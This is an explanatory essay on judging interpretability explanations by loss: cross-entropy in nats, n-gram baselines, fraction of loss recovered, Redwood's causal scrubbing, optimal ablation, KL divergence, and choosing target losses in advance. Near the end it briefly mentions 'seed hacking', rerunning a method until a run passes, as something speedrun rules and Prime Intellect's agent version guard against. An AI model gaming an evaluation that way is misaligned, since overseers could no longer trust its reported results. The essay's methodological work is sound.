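# How much of a model an interpretation explains, measured by loss

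## Loss, circuits and why an interpretation needs a stated precision

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network does what it does. Developers design the training process, and training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so if a network can add two numbers or finish a sentence in the right tense, researchers have to take it apart to find out how. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. The uses they hope for include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how a system will act in untested situations.

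Those uses depend on the testing step. An interpretation simplifies the network and never matches it exactly, so a test needs a standard for how far off the interpretation can be and still count. One common approach uses loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Researchers compare the loss of the whole network with its loss when it does only what the interpretation describes, and the difference measures how much the interpretation leaves out.

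### Cross-entropy loss and nats

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) also uses this standard definition. Suppose the text is "the kettle began to boil", and after "to" the model gave "boil" a probability of 0.5. Its loss at that position is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. With a probability of 0.05 the loss would be about 3.0, and with a probability of 1 it would be zero. A model's loss on a body of text is the average over all positions, preferably in text that the model did not see in training.

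Two reference points help in reading such figures. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of ln V on every token. For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, V is 50,257, so this loss is 10.82 nats. An untrained network with random weights should start at about that level. At the other end, the loss never reaches zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, however much of it they have read.

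Loss is also easier to interpret when converted to a number of choices. A loss of L nats equals the loss from guessing among e^L equally likely tokens, so 3.5 nats corresponds to a choice among about 33 tokens, and 5.7 nats to a choice among about 300.

### How an interpretation gets a loss of its own

An interpretation is a set of statements about a network, so it can't predict tokens by itself. To give it a loss, researchers have to change the network to work as the statements describe, then measure how well the changed network predicts tokens.

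The interpretation is often a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. The usual test is ablation, which replaces a part's output with something uninformative, such as zero, the part's average output, or its output on some other input. Ablating everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and ablating only the circuit tests whether it is necessary. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary if another circuit in the network does the same job.

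Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, ran both tests on a very simple behaviour, predicting the next token from the current token alone. They searched GPT-2 models and Pythia models (an open family of language models) for the weights responsible by training an on/off switch for each weight while leaving the weight itself unchanged. The training favoured settings that reproduced the statistics of token pairs with few weights switched on. The normalisation layers and the embeddings, which translate tokens into the network's internal numbers and back, stayed on throughout. In Pythia 1B, which has about a billion weights, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough. With all the others set to zero, the network's per-token losses correlated at 0.96 with those of a model that uses only token-pair statistics. In the converse test, removing such a subset from the full network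 left it producing only repetitions of a single frequent token, while removing a random subset of the same size hardly affected the loss.

The same search also finds subsets that predict pairs fairly well in networks with random weights, particularly if the researcher first puts in trained embeddings. A search over a billion switches is a kind of training, so it can create some of the ability it finds. The damage from ablating the subset in the trained network is therefore better evidence than sufficiency that the network uses it.

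Substitution is the other way of making a network follow an interpretation. The researcher replaces a learned component with an exact version of the function it is thought to compute. For example, if the interpretation is that a component computes the cosine of its input, the researcher replaces it with an exact cosine. The result supports the interpretation if the loss stays the same and counts against it if the loss rises sharply.

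A similar test applies to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) as a sum of a few learned features. Researchers hope these features will be easier to interpret than single neurons. To see how much the rewriting discards, they feed the rewritten activations back into the model and measure its loss.

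All of these procedures give the explanation's loss in nats. This loss is nearly always higher than the intact model's, and interpreting the difference is harder than measuring it.

### Vaintrob's claim

In the LessWrong essay *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that there is no such thing as interpreting a neural network outright, "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision".

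He grants that this is a bit banal as it stands, and makes it bite with two extreme cases.

In the coarse example, someone claims to have interpreted Llama, Meta's family of language models, using n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and an n-gram model is essentially a table of counts. To predict the word after "as soon", a 3-gram model finds every occurrence of "as soon" in a large corpus, counts which words came next, and uses their shares as probabilities. Such a table is easy to program on a personal computer and involves no neural network. Yet according to Vaintrob, n-grams of up to three or four words close almost the whole gap between the loss of an untrained network and the loss of an 80-billion-parameter Llama.

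An exact interpretation would have to account for everything the network computes. A network's weights carry traces of their random starting values and of many other chance events in training (Vaintrob describes several such sources of noise), and the interpretation would have to reproduce them all. Two networks that learned the same procedure from different random starts would then need different interpretations.

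Vaintrob calls both positions silly and expects most researchers to agree. But the coarse one is worth checking, because it rests on a factual claim about loss that can be tested against existing measurements.

### What n-grams recover

Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b*, built a GPT-2-style model one component at a time and recorded the loss at each stage. The starting point was 10.82 nats, the loss from uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary. His first working version used only the current token, so it could at best approximate a table of token pairs. It reached 5.91 nats, and 5.73 after he added a normalisation layer. The finished model, with attention to all the earlier tokens in its context, reached 3.42, while OpenAI's original GPT-2 small scored 3.50 on the same test text.

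The gap in loss between an untrained network and GPT-2 small is 7.32 nats, and a model that predicts each token only from the one before it closes 5.09 of them, or about 70%. The comparison is a little rough because the pair model's figure is a training loss from a short run on 92 million tokens, while the other two are losses on held-out text. A full table of pairs might also do somewhat better, since it would have over thirty times as many entries as Thomas's model had weights.

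Older figures give a rough idea of how much three- and four-word sequences would add. Yuret (2006), in *using google as language model*, built n-gram models from Google's counts of word sequences on the web. On a test file of 1,557 words, he measured a loss of 9.31 bits per word with pairs, 8.96 with triples, 8.58 with four-word sequences and 8.55 with five. These are losses per word on one small file, so they can't be compared directly with Thomas's losses per token. Going from pairs to four-word sequences lowered the loss by about half a nat, and going to five lowered it only slightly more. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, also found shrinking gains with 280 million words of training text, where the fifth word lowered the loss by 0.06 bits, the sixth by 0.02 and the seventh by 0.01.

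If we credit the pair model with the full half nat, it covers roughly three quarters of the distance to GPT-2 small. The share would be lower for Llama, which predicts text better. Vaintrob writes "almost all" when he sets up the example and "the majority" a few lines later. The figures support "the majority", and his argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

### Why most of the loss is so little of the model

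The remaining quarter of the gap contains nearly everything people value in a language model. Thomas prompted his models with "Every effort moves you". The pair model wrote "can be a few years" and then repeated "-year" over and over. The finished model continued with "closer to your goals, but if you are unsure of what it takes". The pair model reduces the equivalent number of equally likely choices from 50,257 to about 300, and GPT-2 small reduces it further to 33. On the loss scale, the first reduction is more than twice as large as the second.

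The reason is that the loss is averaged over all positions. Knowing that "the" is common, or that "York" often follows "New", lowers the loss a lot at many positions. Knowing who is speaking in the third chapter of a novel also lowers it a lot, but only at the few positions where the speaker matters, so the effect on the average is small.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and recorded the loss separately for each number of preceding tokens. Over short distances, the loss fell as a power of that number, with an exponent of about 0.27 on Wikipedia articles and 0.33 on simple children's stories, so each doubling of the context reduced the loss by a sixth to a fifth. Going from one token of context to two cuts the loss by the same proportion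 as going from ten to twenty. A short table of counts therefore does well with only a few tokens, but it misses the further reductions that come from longer contexts. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that English text in many cases keeps becoming more predictable until the reader has at least 10,000 characters of context. A 4-gram model uses only the previous three words, which total fewer than twenty characters on average.

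This does not make the n-gram account of Llama false. Chang and Bergen's experiments show that real networks contain machinery for token pairs and depend on it. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) found that rules built from n-gram counts agreed with a transformer's top prediction in 79% of cases on children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia, though agreement on the top choice is a looser standard than loss, which depends on the probabilities themselves. But Chang and Bergen also report that the losses of the full Pythia 1B correlate with those of a pair model at only 0.63. The trained network still has its pair circuit, but it has built a great deal on top of it that the n-gram account does not describe. Vaintrob adds that the n-gram model has a worse loss than GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the series, or even a much smaller transformer. The n-gram account therefore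 does not explain Llama, because it does not distinguish Llama from a network far weaker than GPT-1.

Vaintrob thinks the two extremes return in less obvious forms in published work. In a footnote he mentions papers that report excellent results while explaining less of the loss than token pairs would. He calls these rare and names none, so we have only his word for it. By Thomas's figures, an interpretation of GPT-2 small with a loss of 5.8 nats would close more than two thirds of the gap, which sounds respectable, but it would predict text slightly worse than a model that looks at only one token.

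### Two separate questions

If every interpretation holds only at some precision, a researcher who presents one should state how precise it is. To measure this, the researcher runs the network according to the interpretation and records the loss. That figure means little unless the baseline and the test text are also stated. Vaintrob warns that ablation and substitution both have serious problems, so the measurement is not routine.

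How precise an interpretation should be depends on what it is for, and no measurement on the interpretation can settle that. Vaintrob acknowledges that calling loss precision essential "doesn't tell you what loss precision scales are interesting". Suppose an account of GPT-2 small has a loss of 4.0 nats per token, against the model's own 3.5. That might be enough for someone who wants to know roughly how the network keeps track of grammar. But anyone who wants assurance that the network does nothing besides what the account describes still has to explain the remaining half a nat, which in Yuret's figures was the entire difference in loss between using word pairs and using four-word sequences.

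## The fraction of loss recovered

A common way to report how much an interpretation leaves out is as a percentage. Besides the model's loss and the explanation's loss, the percentage needs a baseline loss, the loss that counts as having explained nothing. The fraction of loss recovered is then

(baseline loss − explanation's loss) / (baseline loss − model loss).

An explanation that predicts as well as the model scores 100%, and one that predicts no better than the baseline scores 0%. For example, token pairs close 70% of the gap in loss between the baseline of uniform guessing and GPT-2 small, so they score 70%.

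### How the baseline changes the percentage

The formula doesn't specify the baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the score a lot. Suppose we replace one layer of GPT-2 small with an explanation of that layer, run the rest of the network as usual, and find that the loss rises from 3.5 to 4.0 nats. The table gives this explanation's score against four baselines. Only the baseline loss for uniform guessing is a real figure, and the others are round numbers chosen for illustration.

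| Baseline | Baseline loss (nats) | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess over the vocabulary | 10.82 | 93% |
| Guess from how common each token is | 7.5 | 88% |
| Model with the layer's output set to zero | 5.5 | 75% |
| Model with the layer's output taken from another text | 4.75 | 60% |

The explanation fails to recover the same half nat of loss in every row. Uniform guesses and token frequencies don't use the context, so scores measured against them also include the loss reduction from all the other layers. Against a uniform guess, even setting the layer to zero would score 73%. The ablation baselines isolate the layer's own contribution, but the score then depends on how the researcher ablates the layer.

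### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, built a general test of interpretations around this score, described in *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022). The first step is to turn an informal interpretation into a precise hypothesis. One graph represents the network, with a node for each computation and arrows showing what feeds into what. A smaller graph represents the interpretation, and its nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is above 3. The hypothesis matches each node of the smaller graph to a node of the network.

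Each match implies that the network's activation at that node matters only through the answer to the matching question, so activations from any two inputs with the same answer should be interchangeable there. Nodes without a match should be irrelevant, so their activations should be replaceable with those from any input.

Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps at once. In one of the examples that Chan and colleagues give, the network receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, node A computes whether the first number is above 3, node B whether the second is, and node D whether at least one of them is. The third number and a further node, C, play no part. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

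1. It draws a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and notes the correct answer for it.
2. It draws a random input that gives the same answer at D, say (8, 0, 4), where 8 is above 3.
3. For A it draws another input whose first number is above 3, as 8 is. For B it draws one whose second number is not above 3, as 0 is not.
4. For C, and for the numbers that A and B should ignore, it draws inputs without any restriction.
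5. It computes the network's output from these pieces and scores it against the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many such draws, and it serves as the explanation's loss. If the hypothesis is right, the swaps don't worsen the model's performance, so the scrubbed loss equals the model's own.

The method also supplies a baseline. If the hypothesis is that the network's output is unrelated to its input, every input is interchangeable with every other, and the test amounts to shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* uses the loss after this shuffle as the zero point. This loss is higher than that of a sensible guess made without looking at the input, because the shuffled outputs are as confident as before but no longer match the inputs.

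Chan and colleagues take replacement activations from other inputs because they want to test whether a component carries information relevant to the task. They call a component unimportant if it carries none, which is different from saying that the network would run equally well with the component deleted. Replacing activations with zeros or averages can give the wrong answer about whether a component is unimportant in this sense. The appendix describes a network with three modules, trained so that the third takes over if the second drops out. Setting the second module to zero activates the third, so the second appears to do nothing. Giving the second an activation from another input lowers performance, which shows that the network was relying on it.

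Setting a module to its average can also mislead. If doing so happens to push a model's numerical answers upwards, the ablation will look harmful on data where the answers were already too high and helpful where they were too low, even if the module is irrelevant in both cases.

### The bracket checker

The team first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced, as (()) is and )( is not. The network has three layers, each with two attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. On random strings, it had a loss of 0.0003 and an accuracy of 99.99%. After the shuffle, its loss was 4.30.

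A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and, reading from right to left, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. The team's earlier work suggested that two heads check the first condition and another checks the second.

That hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. Adding that the two counting heads also detect whether the string starts with an opening bracket raised the score to 93%. More detail about where the heads get their information lowered it to 88% when the detail covered the counting heads, 84% when it covered the tally head, and 72% when it covered both. Most of the drop came from the tally head. It responds to a failure at any position, and the test gives it a separately drawn input for each position, so a trace of imbalance in one of those inputs can make it reject a balanced string.

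Discarding the quantity that a hypothesis treats as key can lower the score only slightly. In the detailed account of the counting heads, that quantity is the proportion of opening brackets, which a head in the first layer computes. When the team replaced that head's output with its output on random strings, the score fell only from 88% to 84%.

The full hypothesis, with its 72%, had a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26 has a loss of

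−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573.

The network therefore predicted much worse than a constant guess when run as the hypothesis describes. A co-author pointed this out in a comment after publication. The comment gives the score as 80% in one place and 72% in another. The results table and the formula both give 72%, since (4.30 − 1.22) / 4.30 is 0.72. The closest figure to 80% in the table is 81%, for a narrower hypothesis with a loss of 0.81.

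The next table sets the team's scores beside those that the same losses would earn if the constant guess were the baseline.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered, shuffled baseline | Recovered, constant-guess baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads count, one keeps the tally | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| Counting heads also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| With detail on the counting heads | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
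| With detail on the tally head | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| With both details | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

On the team's own scale, the constant guess would score 87%.

The author who raised the problem still thought the explanation meaningful, because scrubbing makes the network wrong more often but barely reduces its high confidence. Confident mistakes add a lot of loss, and a constant guess never makes them. The shuffled network, for example, gives the right answer 61% of the time, so its loss of 4.30 means that its wrong answers have an average loss of about 11 nats. The author expected that simply rescaling the scrubbed network's confidence would make it do much better than the constant guess.

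The comment reports no such experiment, but the published accuracy allows a partial check. The scrubbed network was right on 82% of strings, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". If it gave each of its verdicts a probability of 0.82, its loss would be 0.47, lower than the constant guess's 0.573. That would close about 18% of the gap between the constant guess and the real network, and perhaps more if the network's confidence helps predict which verdicts are right. So the defence holds, but for a score much lower than 72%. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such a score without very extensive justification.

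### Induction heads

The team's other test case was the induction head, a known mechanism that helps language models continue repeated text. If "urs" was followed by "ley" earlier in a passage about the Dursleys, then at the next "urs" the head finds the earlier one and raises the probability of "ley". *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the test to a model with two layers of attention heads and nothing else, on text selected so that induction is likely to help. The model's loss on this text was 0.160. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs from other texts raised the loss to 0.213, which the team used as the baseline.

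On the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it. The induction head in the second layer compares the current token with these marks and copies the token whose mark matches. The team tested three parts of this account separately. The part about what the induction head copies recovered 90% of the loss, the part about the marks 79%, and the part about what the induction head searches for 51%. All three together recovered 35%.

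The researchers then let more information through. Allowing for the average effect of all the first-layer heads gave a score of 62%, and allowing for matches on three consecutive tokens instead of one gave 76%. Running several first-layer heads without restriction raised the score to 91% but did not explain what those heads contribute. A final version replaced three of those heads with the rule that each attends only to the current token, and scored 86%.

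The score depends heavily on the baseline. The entire gap here is 0.053 nats, and the standard account misses about 0.034 nats of it. With a uniform guess over any ordinary vocabulary as the baseline, the same account would have scored above 99%, and there would have seemed to be no reason to refine it.

These comparisons hold whatever the percentages mean in absolute terms, because they use one model, one set of texts and one baseline, and the standard account clearly misses routes that the refined versions include. A single score is harder to interpret. In a comment on *Causal Scrubbing* a few months after publication, one of its authors wrote that his biggest regret was wrongly thinking he knew how to interpret the "loss explained" numbers. He couldn't tell whether the explanations were basically wrong or mostly right with minor factors missing. A score of 95% would have inclined him to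 accept an explanation as basically correct, but a threshold like that needs its own justification.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote in a later review that he still found this the most reasonable measure of how much one has explained, "by a pretty large margin". He thought the method made explanations look bad because they were unimpressive, and the group gave up interpretability research within months, partly because of these results. The percentages don't easily support that judgment of the explanations, since a score of 35% on one baseline can be 99% on another.

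### Matching the data and matching the model

A different weakness comes from averaging the loss. Suppose a model chooses between two answers on two equally common kinds of question. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on one kind and 0.3 on the other, for an average loss of 0.65. An explanation that gives 0.3 on the first kind and 0.9 on the second has the same average loss, so it recovers 100% of the loss even though it disagrees with the model on every question.

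*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports this kind of cancellation in artificial networks whose workings were known in advance. The method confirmed correct hypotheses and could measure how wrong an incorrect one was. But some false hypotheses also recovered the full loss, because the scrubbed model did better than the original on some inputs and worse on others. This can only happen if the original model has room for improvement, and a language model with a loss of 3.5 nats has far more than the bracket checker, whose loss of 0.0003 leaves almost none. Comparing the losses input by input would reveal the cancellation.

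An explanation scores above 100% if its loss is lower than the model's. With a baseline of 5.5 and a model loss of 3.5, an explanation with a loss of 3.4 recovers 105%. This can happen when the explanation leaves out something that hurts the model on the test data. In the indirect object identification task, for example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Some of its attention heads counteract the heuristic that produces the right name. These heads may be useful elsewhere, but on these prompts they only increase the loss, so an explanation that omits them can have a lower loss than the model.

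Swapping activations can also improve the loss by accident. In the bracket experiments, the team split the tally head's input into several terms and drew each from a different string. This made the hypothesis more specific, which should have lowered the score, but the score rose from 77% to 84% because mixing the terms had diluted misleading signs of imbalance in the head's input. The team rejected the gain as unjustified, since the hypothesis equally allowed drawing all the terms from one string. They therefore warn in the appendix that the percentage can fall below zero or exceed 100%. They treat it as an aid to comparing losses and call it "not very meaningful as a fraction".

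Both troubles arise because cross-entropy compares the explanation with the data. A researcher can compare it with the model instead, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives token t a probability p(t) and the explanation gives it q(t), the divergence at that position is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)],

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree exactly and positive otherwise, so a surplus at one position can't pay for a deficit at another. In the example with two kinds of question, the cross-entropy gap is zero and the average divergence is 0.91 nats. An explanation that predicts the data better than the model does gets no credit for it either.

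If the next token followed the model's probabilities p, the expected rise in cross-entropy from using q in place of p would be exactly KL(p‖q). The further the model's probabilities are from the true ones, the more the two measures can differ.

This makes KL divergence the stricter standard. An explanation reaches zero divergence only if it also reproduces the model's mistakes and random quirks. The Redwood team considered comparing the full distribution of the model's behaviour but decided against it for a similar reason, because there would then be a great deal to explain about a network with random weights, even though it does nothing interesting. Cross-entropy is more suitable for explaining why a model predicts well, while KL divergence is better for predicting what the model will do, including its errors.

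### Optimal ablation

Changing the measure doesn't settle which ablation to use. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to make that choice less arbitrary. To find how well a model could do on a task without a given component, they replace the component's output with the same constant for every input, chosen to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the full model's.

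They argue that a replacement value can do two kinds of damage. It removes the information that the component carried about the input, which is the effect they want to measure. It can also feed the rest of the network false information, which they call spoofing. For instance, an activation from another text may cause later layers to treat the present text as if it were that one. If two replacements both remove all the information and one does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

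Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that minimizes expected loss. No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss. To see why, let g(a) be the expected loss when the component's output is fixed at a. Zero ablation gives g(0), mean ablation gives g at the component's average output, and resampling gives the average of g over the values it draws. None of these can be lower than the minimum of g, which is the loss under optimal ablation. In practice, Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average output.

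They ablated attention heads and other blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect object identification task. For the median component, ablating with the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as ablating with zeros, 33% as much as using the mean, and 18% as much as resampling. On their account, spoofing typically made up more than four fifths of the damage measured by resampling.

Whole circuits show the same pattern. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections, ablated everything else, and measured the divergence from the full model. Optimal constants gave 88% less divergence than resampling and 62% less than averages. The ablation method also affected how circuits that researchers had worked out by hand compared with those found by automatic search. With the older methods, the search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less divergence than the hand-made one for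 this task. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less divergence than the hand-made one.

Optimal ablation can raise or lower the fraction of loss recovered. It gives a lower baseline loss, which lowers the score for a given explanation's loss. For the bracket checker's final output, the best constant is effectively the constant guess, which has a loss of 0.573. But if a researcher also uses optimal constants to switch off everything outside the explanation, the explanation's loss falls too, which raises the score. The explanation's loss of 1.22 was measured with resampling, so comparing it with an optimal baseline without measuring it again would unfairly lower the score.

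Li and Janson acknowledge that their constants don't remove all spoofing, because some components may have no neutral value. Fitting the constants may also bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this unlikely on complex tasks, since a network would gain little from keeping so many unused mechanisms.

Their method also answers a different question from Redwood's. It measures how well the network could perform without a module, rather than whether the network was using it. In the network whose third module takes over from the second, the optimal constant for the second may well be the value that brings in the third. The loss would then barely rise, even though the network was using the second module.

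## Target loss and measured recovery

The fraction of loss recovered measures how much of a model an explanation accounts for. To decide whether that is enough, a researcher also needs a target loss, which is the loss an explanation must reach to count as explaining the model. The researcher chooses this target, but it is easy to confuse with the explanation's measured loss.

In a comment on *Dmitry's Koan*, Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, said he liked the idea of tying an explanation to a level of loss, such as explaining GPT-2 to a loss of 3.0 rather than 2.9. But he couldn't tell whether Vaintrob was proposing how to choose the loss that an interpretation should recover, or how to check whether it does.

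The essay does some of both. Its recipe for experiments starts by choosing a loss L between the baseline loss and the model's own, and a separate passage suggests which values to choose. Vaintrob replied that this part was confusing and that he wanted to rewrite it. Elsewhere in the thread, he wrote that he had tried to do too many things in one post.

### Explaining GPT-2 to a loss of 3.0

Suppose that GPT-2 has a loss of 2.9 nats and the target is 3.0. With uniform guessing as the baseline, the target demands a recovery of

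(10.82 − 3.0) / (10.82 − 2.9) = 7.82 / 7.92 = 98.7%.

A researcher runs the network according to an explanation and measures a loss of 3.4. The explanation recovers 93.7% of the loss (7.42 / 7.92) but misses the target, because its loss is 0.5 nats above the model's and the target allows a gap of only 0.1. A loss of 3.4 is equivalent to choosing among about 30 equally likely tokens, compared with about 18 for the model and 20 for the target.

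Recovery percentages are too coarse to show whether a loss meets the target unless the researcher reports decimals. One percentage point on this scale is 0.08 nats, so "99%" could mean any loss from 2.94 to 3.02 nats, and some of those losses miss the target.

A target in nats also doesn't depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 5.7 nats instead, roughly the loss of a token-pair model, the required recovery falls to 96.4% and the measured recovery to 82.1%, but the measured loss of 3.4 nats is still above the target of 3.0.

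The figures of 2.9 and 3.0 are illustrative, and Heimersheim names no dataset. The documentation of *nanoGPT*, a public codebase for training small GPT models, reports a loss of about 3.11 for GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's private training data. Further training on OpenWebText lowers the loss to about 2.85. A hobbyist's model card, *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, reports roughly 3.29 for the original GPT-2 small on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and Thomas measured 3.50 on his test text.

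The losses of the unmodified GPT-2 small on these three texts span 0.39 nats, about four times the gap between 2.9 and 3.0. The model would miss a target of 3.0 on all three texts, so an explanation that reproduced it perfectly would miss too.

### Ways to state a target

An absolute target loss, such as 3.0, is harder to meet in some cases than in others. The next table shows the gap this target permits in each case, and the target loss that would permit a gap of 0.1 nats.

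| Model and text | Model's loss | Room left by a target of 3.0 | Loss required by a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small on OpenWebText | 3.11 | −0.11 | 3.21 |
| GPT-2 small on FineWeb-Edu | 3.29 | −0.29 | 3.39 |
| GPT-2 small on Thomas's text | 3.50 | −0.50 | 3.60 |
| GPT-2 small, further trained, on OpenWebText | 2.85 | 0.15 | 2.95 |

An absolute target therefore makes sense only for a named text. Outside interpretability, the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as quickly as possible, sets such a target. Entrants must reach a loss of 3.28 nats, which Andrej Karpathy's 2024 replication of GPT-2 small also reached, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The rules in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's codebase, specify that the loss is measured on the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation set of FineWeb, a large public collection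 of web pages.

A permitted gap, such as "within 0.1 nats of the model", limits how much predictive ability the explanation may lose, and it adjusts to the text and the model. But 0.1 nats may represent much more of what a strong model has learned than of what a weak one has. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 nats as "a lot worse" than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because of the training compute needed to recover the difference. Keeping the same gap while moving to better models therefore relaxes the standard.

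When the baseline is uniform guessing, requiring a percentage of recovery is like setting a maximum loss gap. For every row of the table, a 98.7% requirement allows a gap of about 0.10 nats. The same requirement can be far stricter with an ablation baseline. In Redwood's induction experiment, the baseline and model losses differed by 0.053 nats, so requiring 98.7% would have allowed a gap of only 0.0007 nats.

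Heimersheim's other example, explaining indirect object identification "with 95% accuracy", uses task accuracy. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a circuit in GPT-2 small for this task, the one with Mary and John. The phrase could mean that the explanation must give the right name on 95% of prompts, or that it must give the same name as the model on 95% of them.

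On the first reading, how strict the target is depends on how often the model itself is right. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tested GPT-2 small on all of the roughly 9 million prompts that fit one family of the original templates. The model preferred the wrong name on 1.348% of them, so a 95% target would let an explanation make nearly four times as many mistakes as the model. *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm* used 128 pairs of prompts. The model was right on 95.4% of the ordinary prompts and 94.5% of a version with an incidental extra name. To meet the same target on the ordinary prompts, an explanation could have an error rate at most 0.4 percentage points above the model's. The model itself falls short of the target on the altered prompts.

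The second reading holds agreement with the model constant, so it carries over better between sets of prompts. On either reading, though, accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so an explanation that gives the right name a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 0.99. Vaintrob sees this as an advantage, because some models can easily lower their loss by rescaling their confidence, which doesn't affect accuracy.

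A target can also be the performance level of a named weaker model. Heimersheim's example is a sparse autoencoder on Anthropic's Claude 5 that recovers "Claude 2-levels of performance". Vaintrob wrote that an interpretation of Claude 5 that reached Claude 2's level would be a massive triumph.

Suppose the model to explain is the further-trained GPT-2 small, which has a loss of 2.85 on OpenWebText, and the target is the original model's loss of 3.11. The allowed increase in loss is 0.26 nats, so the explanation could leave out everything that the further training added. On another text, the researcher would measure both models again, and the allowed increase would change. Using a weaker model's loss as the target therefore fixes the standard of ability rather than the number of nats.

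The two models must be comparable for this to work. Vaintrob advises comparing only base models, which have had no fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the loss unpredictably. Losses per token also aren't comparable between models with different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, because a tokenizer with longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions. For this reason *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) does not compare the absolute scores of two model families, SmolLM2 and Gemma.

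A model's loss also depends on its vocabulary size. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the loss on OpenWebText fell from 3.37 to 3.12 nats as the vocabulary grew from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. This 0.25-nat drop is again larger than the gap in Heimersheim's example.

One remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, as *The Price of Token Boundaries* (2026) does. If a tokenizer's tokens average 4.5 bytes, a target of 3.0 nats per token is 0.67 nats per byte. For a model whose tokens average 4 bytes, the same target is 2.67 nats per token.

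### Why the target has to come first

Suppose the researcher who measured 3.4 had set no target beforehand, and now says that 3.5 was close enough. The explanation could not have failed, because the researcher could have chosen a target above any measured loss. The measurement is still informative, and readers can compare it with their own target, but a target chosen afterward doesn't support the claim that the explanation met a standard.

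The same effect occurs when a researcher tries several test texts, ablation methods or versions of the explanation and reports the one with the lowest loss. Suppose chance differences between samples of text typically shift a measured loss by 0.03 nats. If a researcher tests 20 equally good explanations, each on its own sample, the lowest measured loss will on average be almost 0.06 nats below the true value. An explanation whose true loss is 3.05 would then often appear to meet a target of 3.0. Measuring the selected explanation again on new text removes this bias.

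Two training runs with identical code end at slightly different losses because of their random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. An entrant in the speedrun could repeat a slightly inadequate method until one run happened to reach the target loss of 3.28. The rules therefore require enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the method's average loss meets the target. Prime Intellect, which gave AI agents a version of the contest, describes its own statistical threshold as a way to prevent "seed hacking".

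Before testing an interpretation, the equivalent precaution is to write down the target, the test text, the ablation method and, if the target is a percentage, the baseline. The precaution also rules out pruning an explanation on the test text until it just reaches the target, since the final loss would then partly result from fitting the explanation to that text. Showing that the target is sensible takes separate arguments.

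### How many tokens separate 3.0 from 2.9

Even with everything fixed in advance, a measured loss is an average over a sample of text, and another sample would give a slightly different average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to handle this for tests of language models. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error,

SE = s / √n,

where n is the number of independent scores and s is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average gives a 95% confidence interval.

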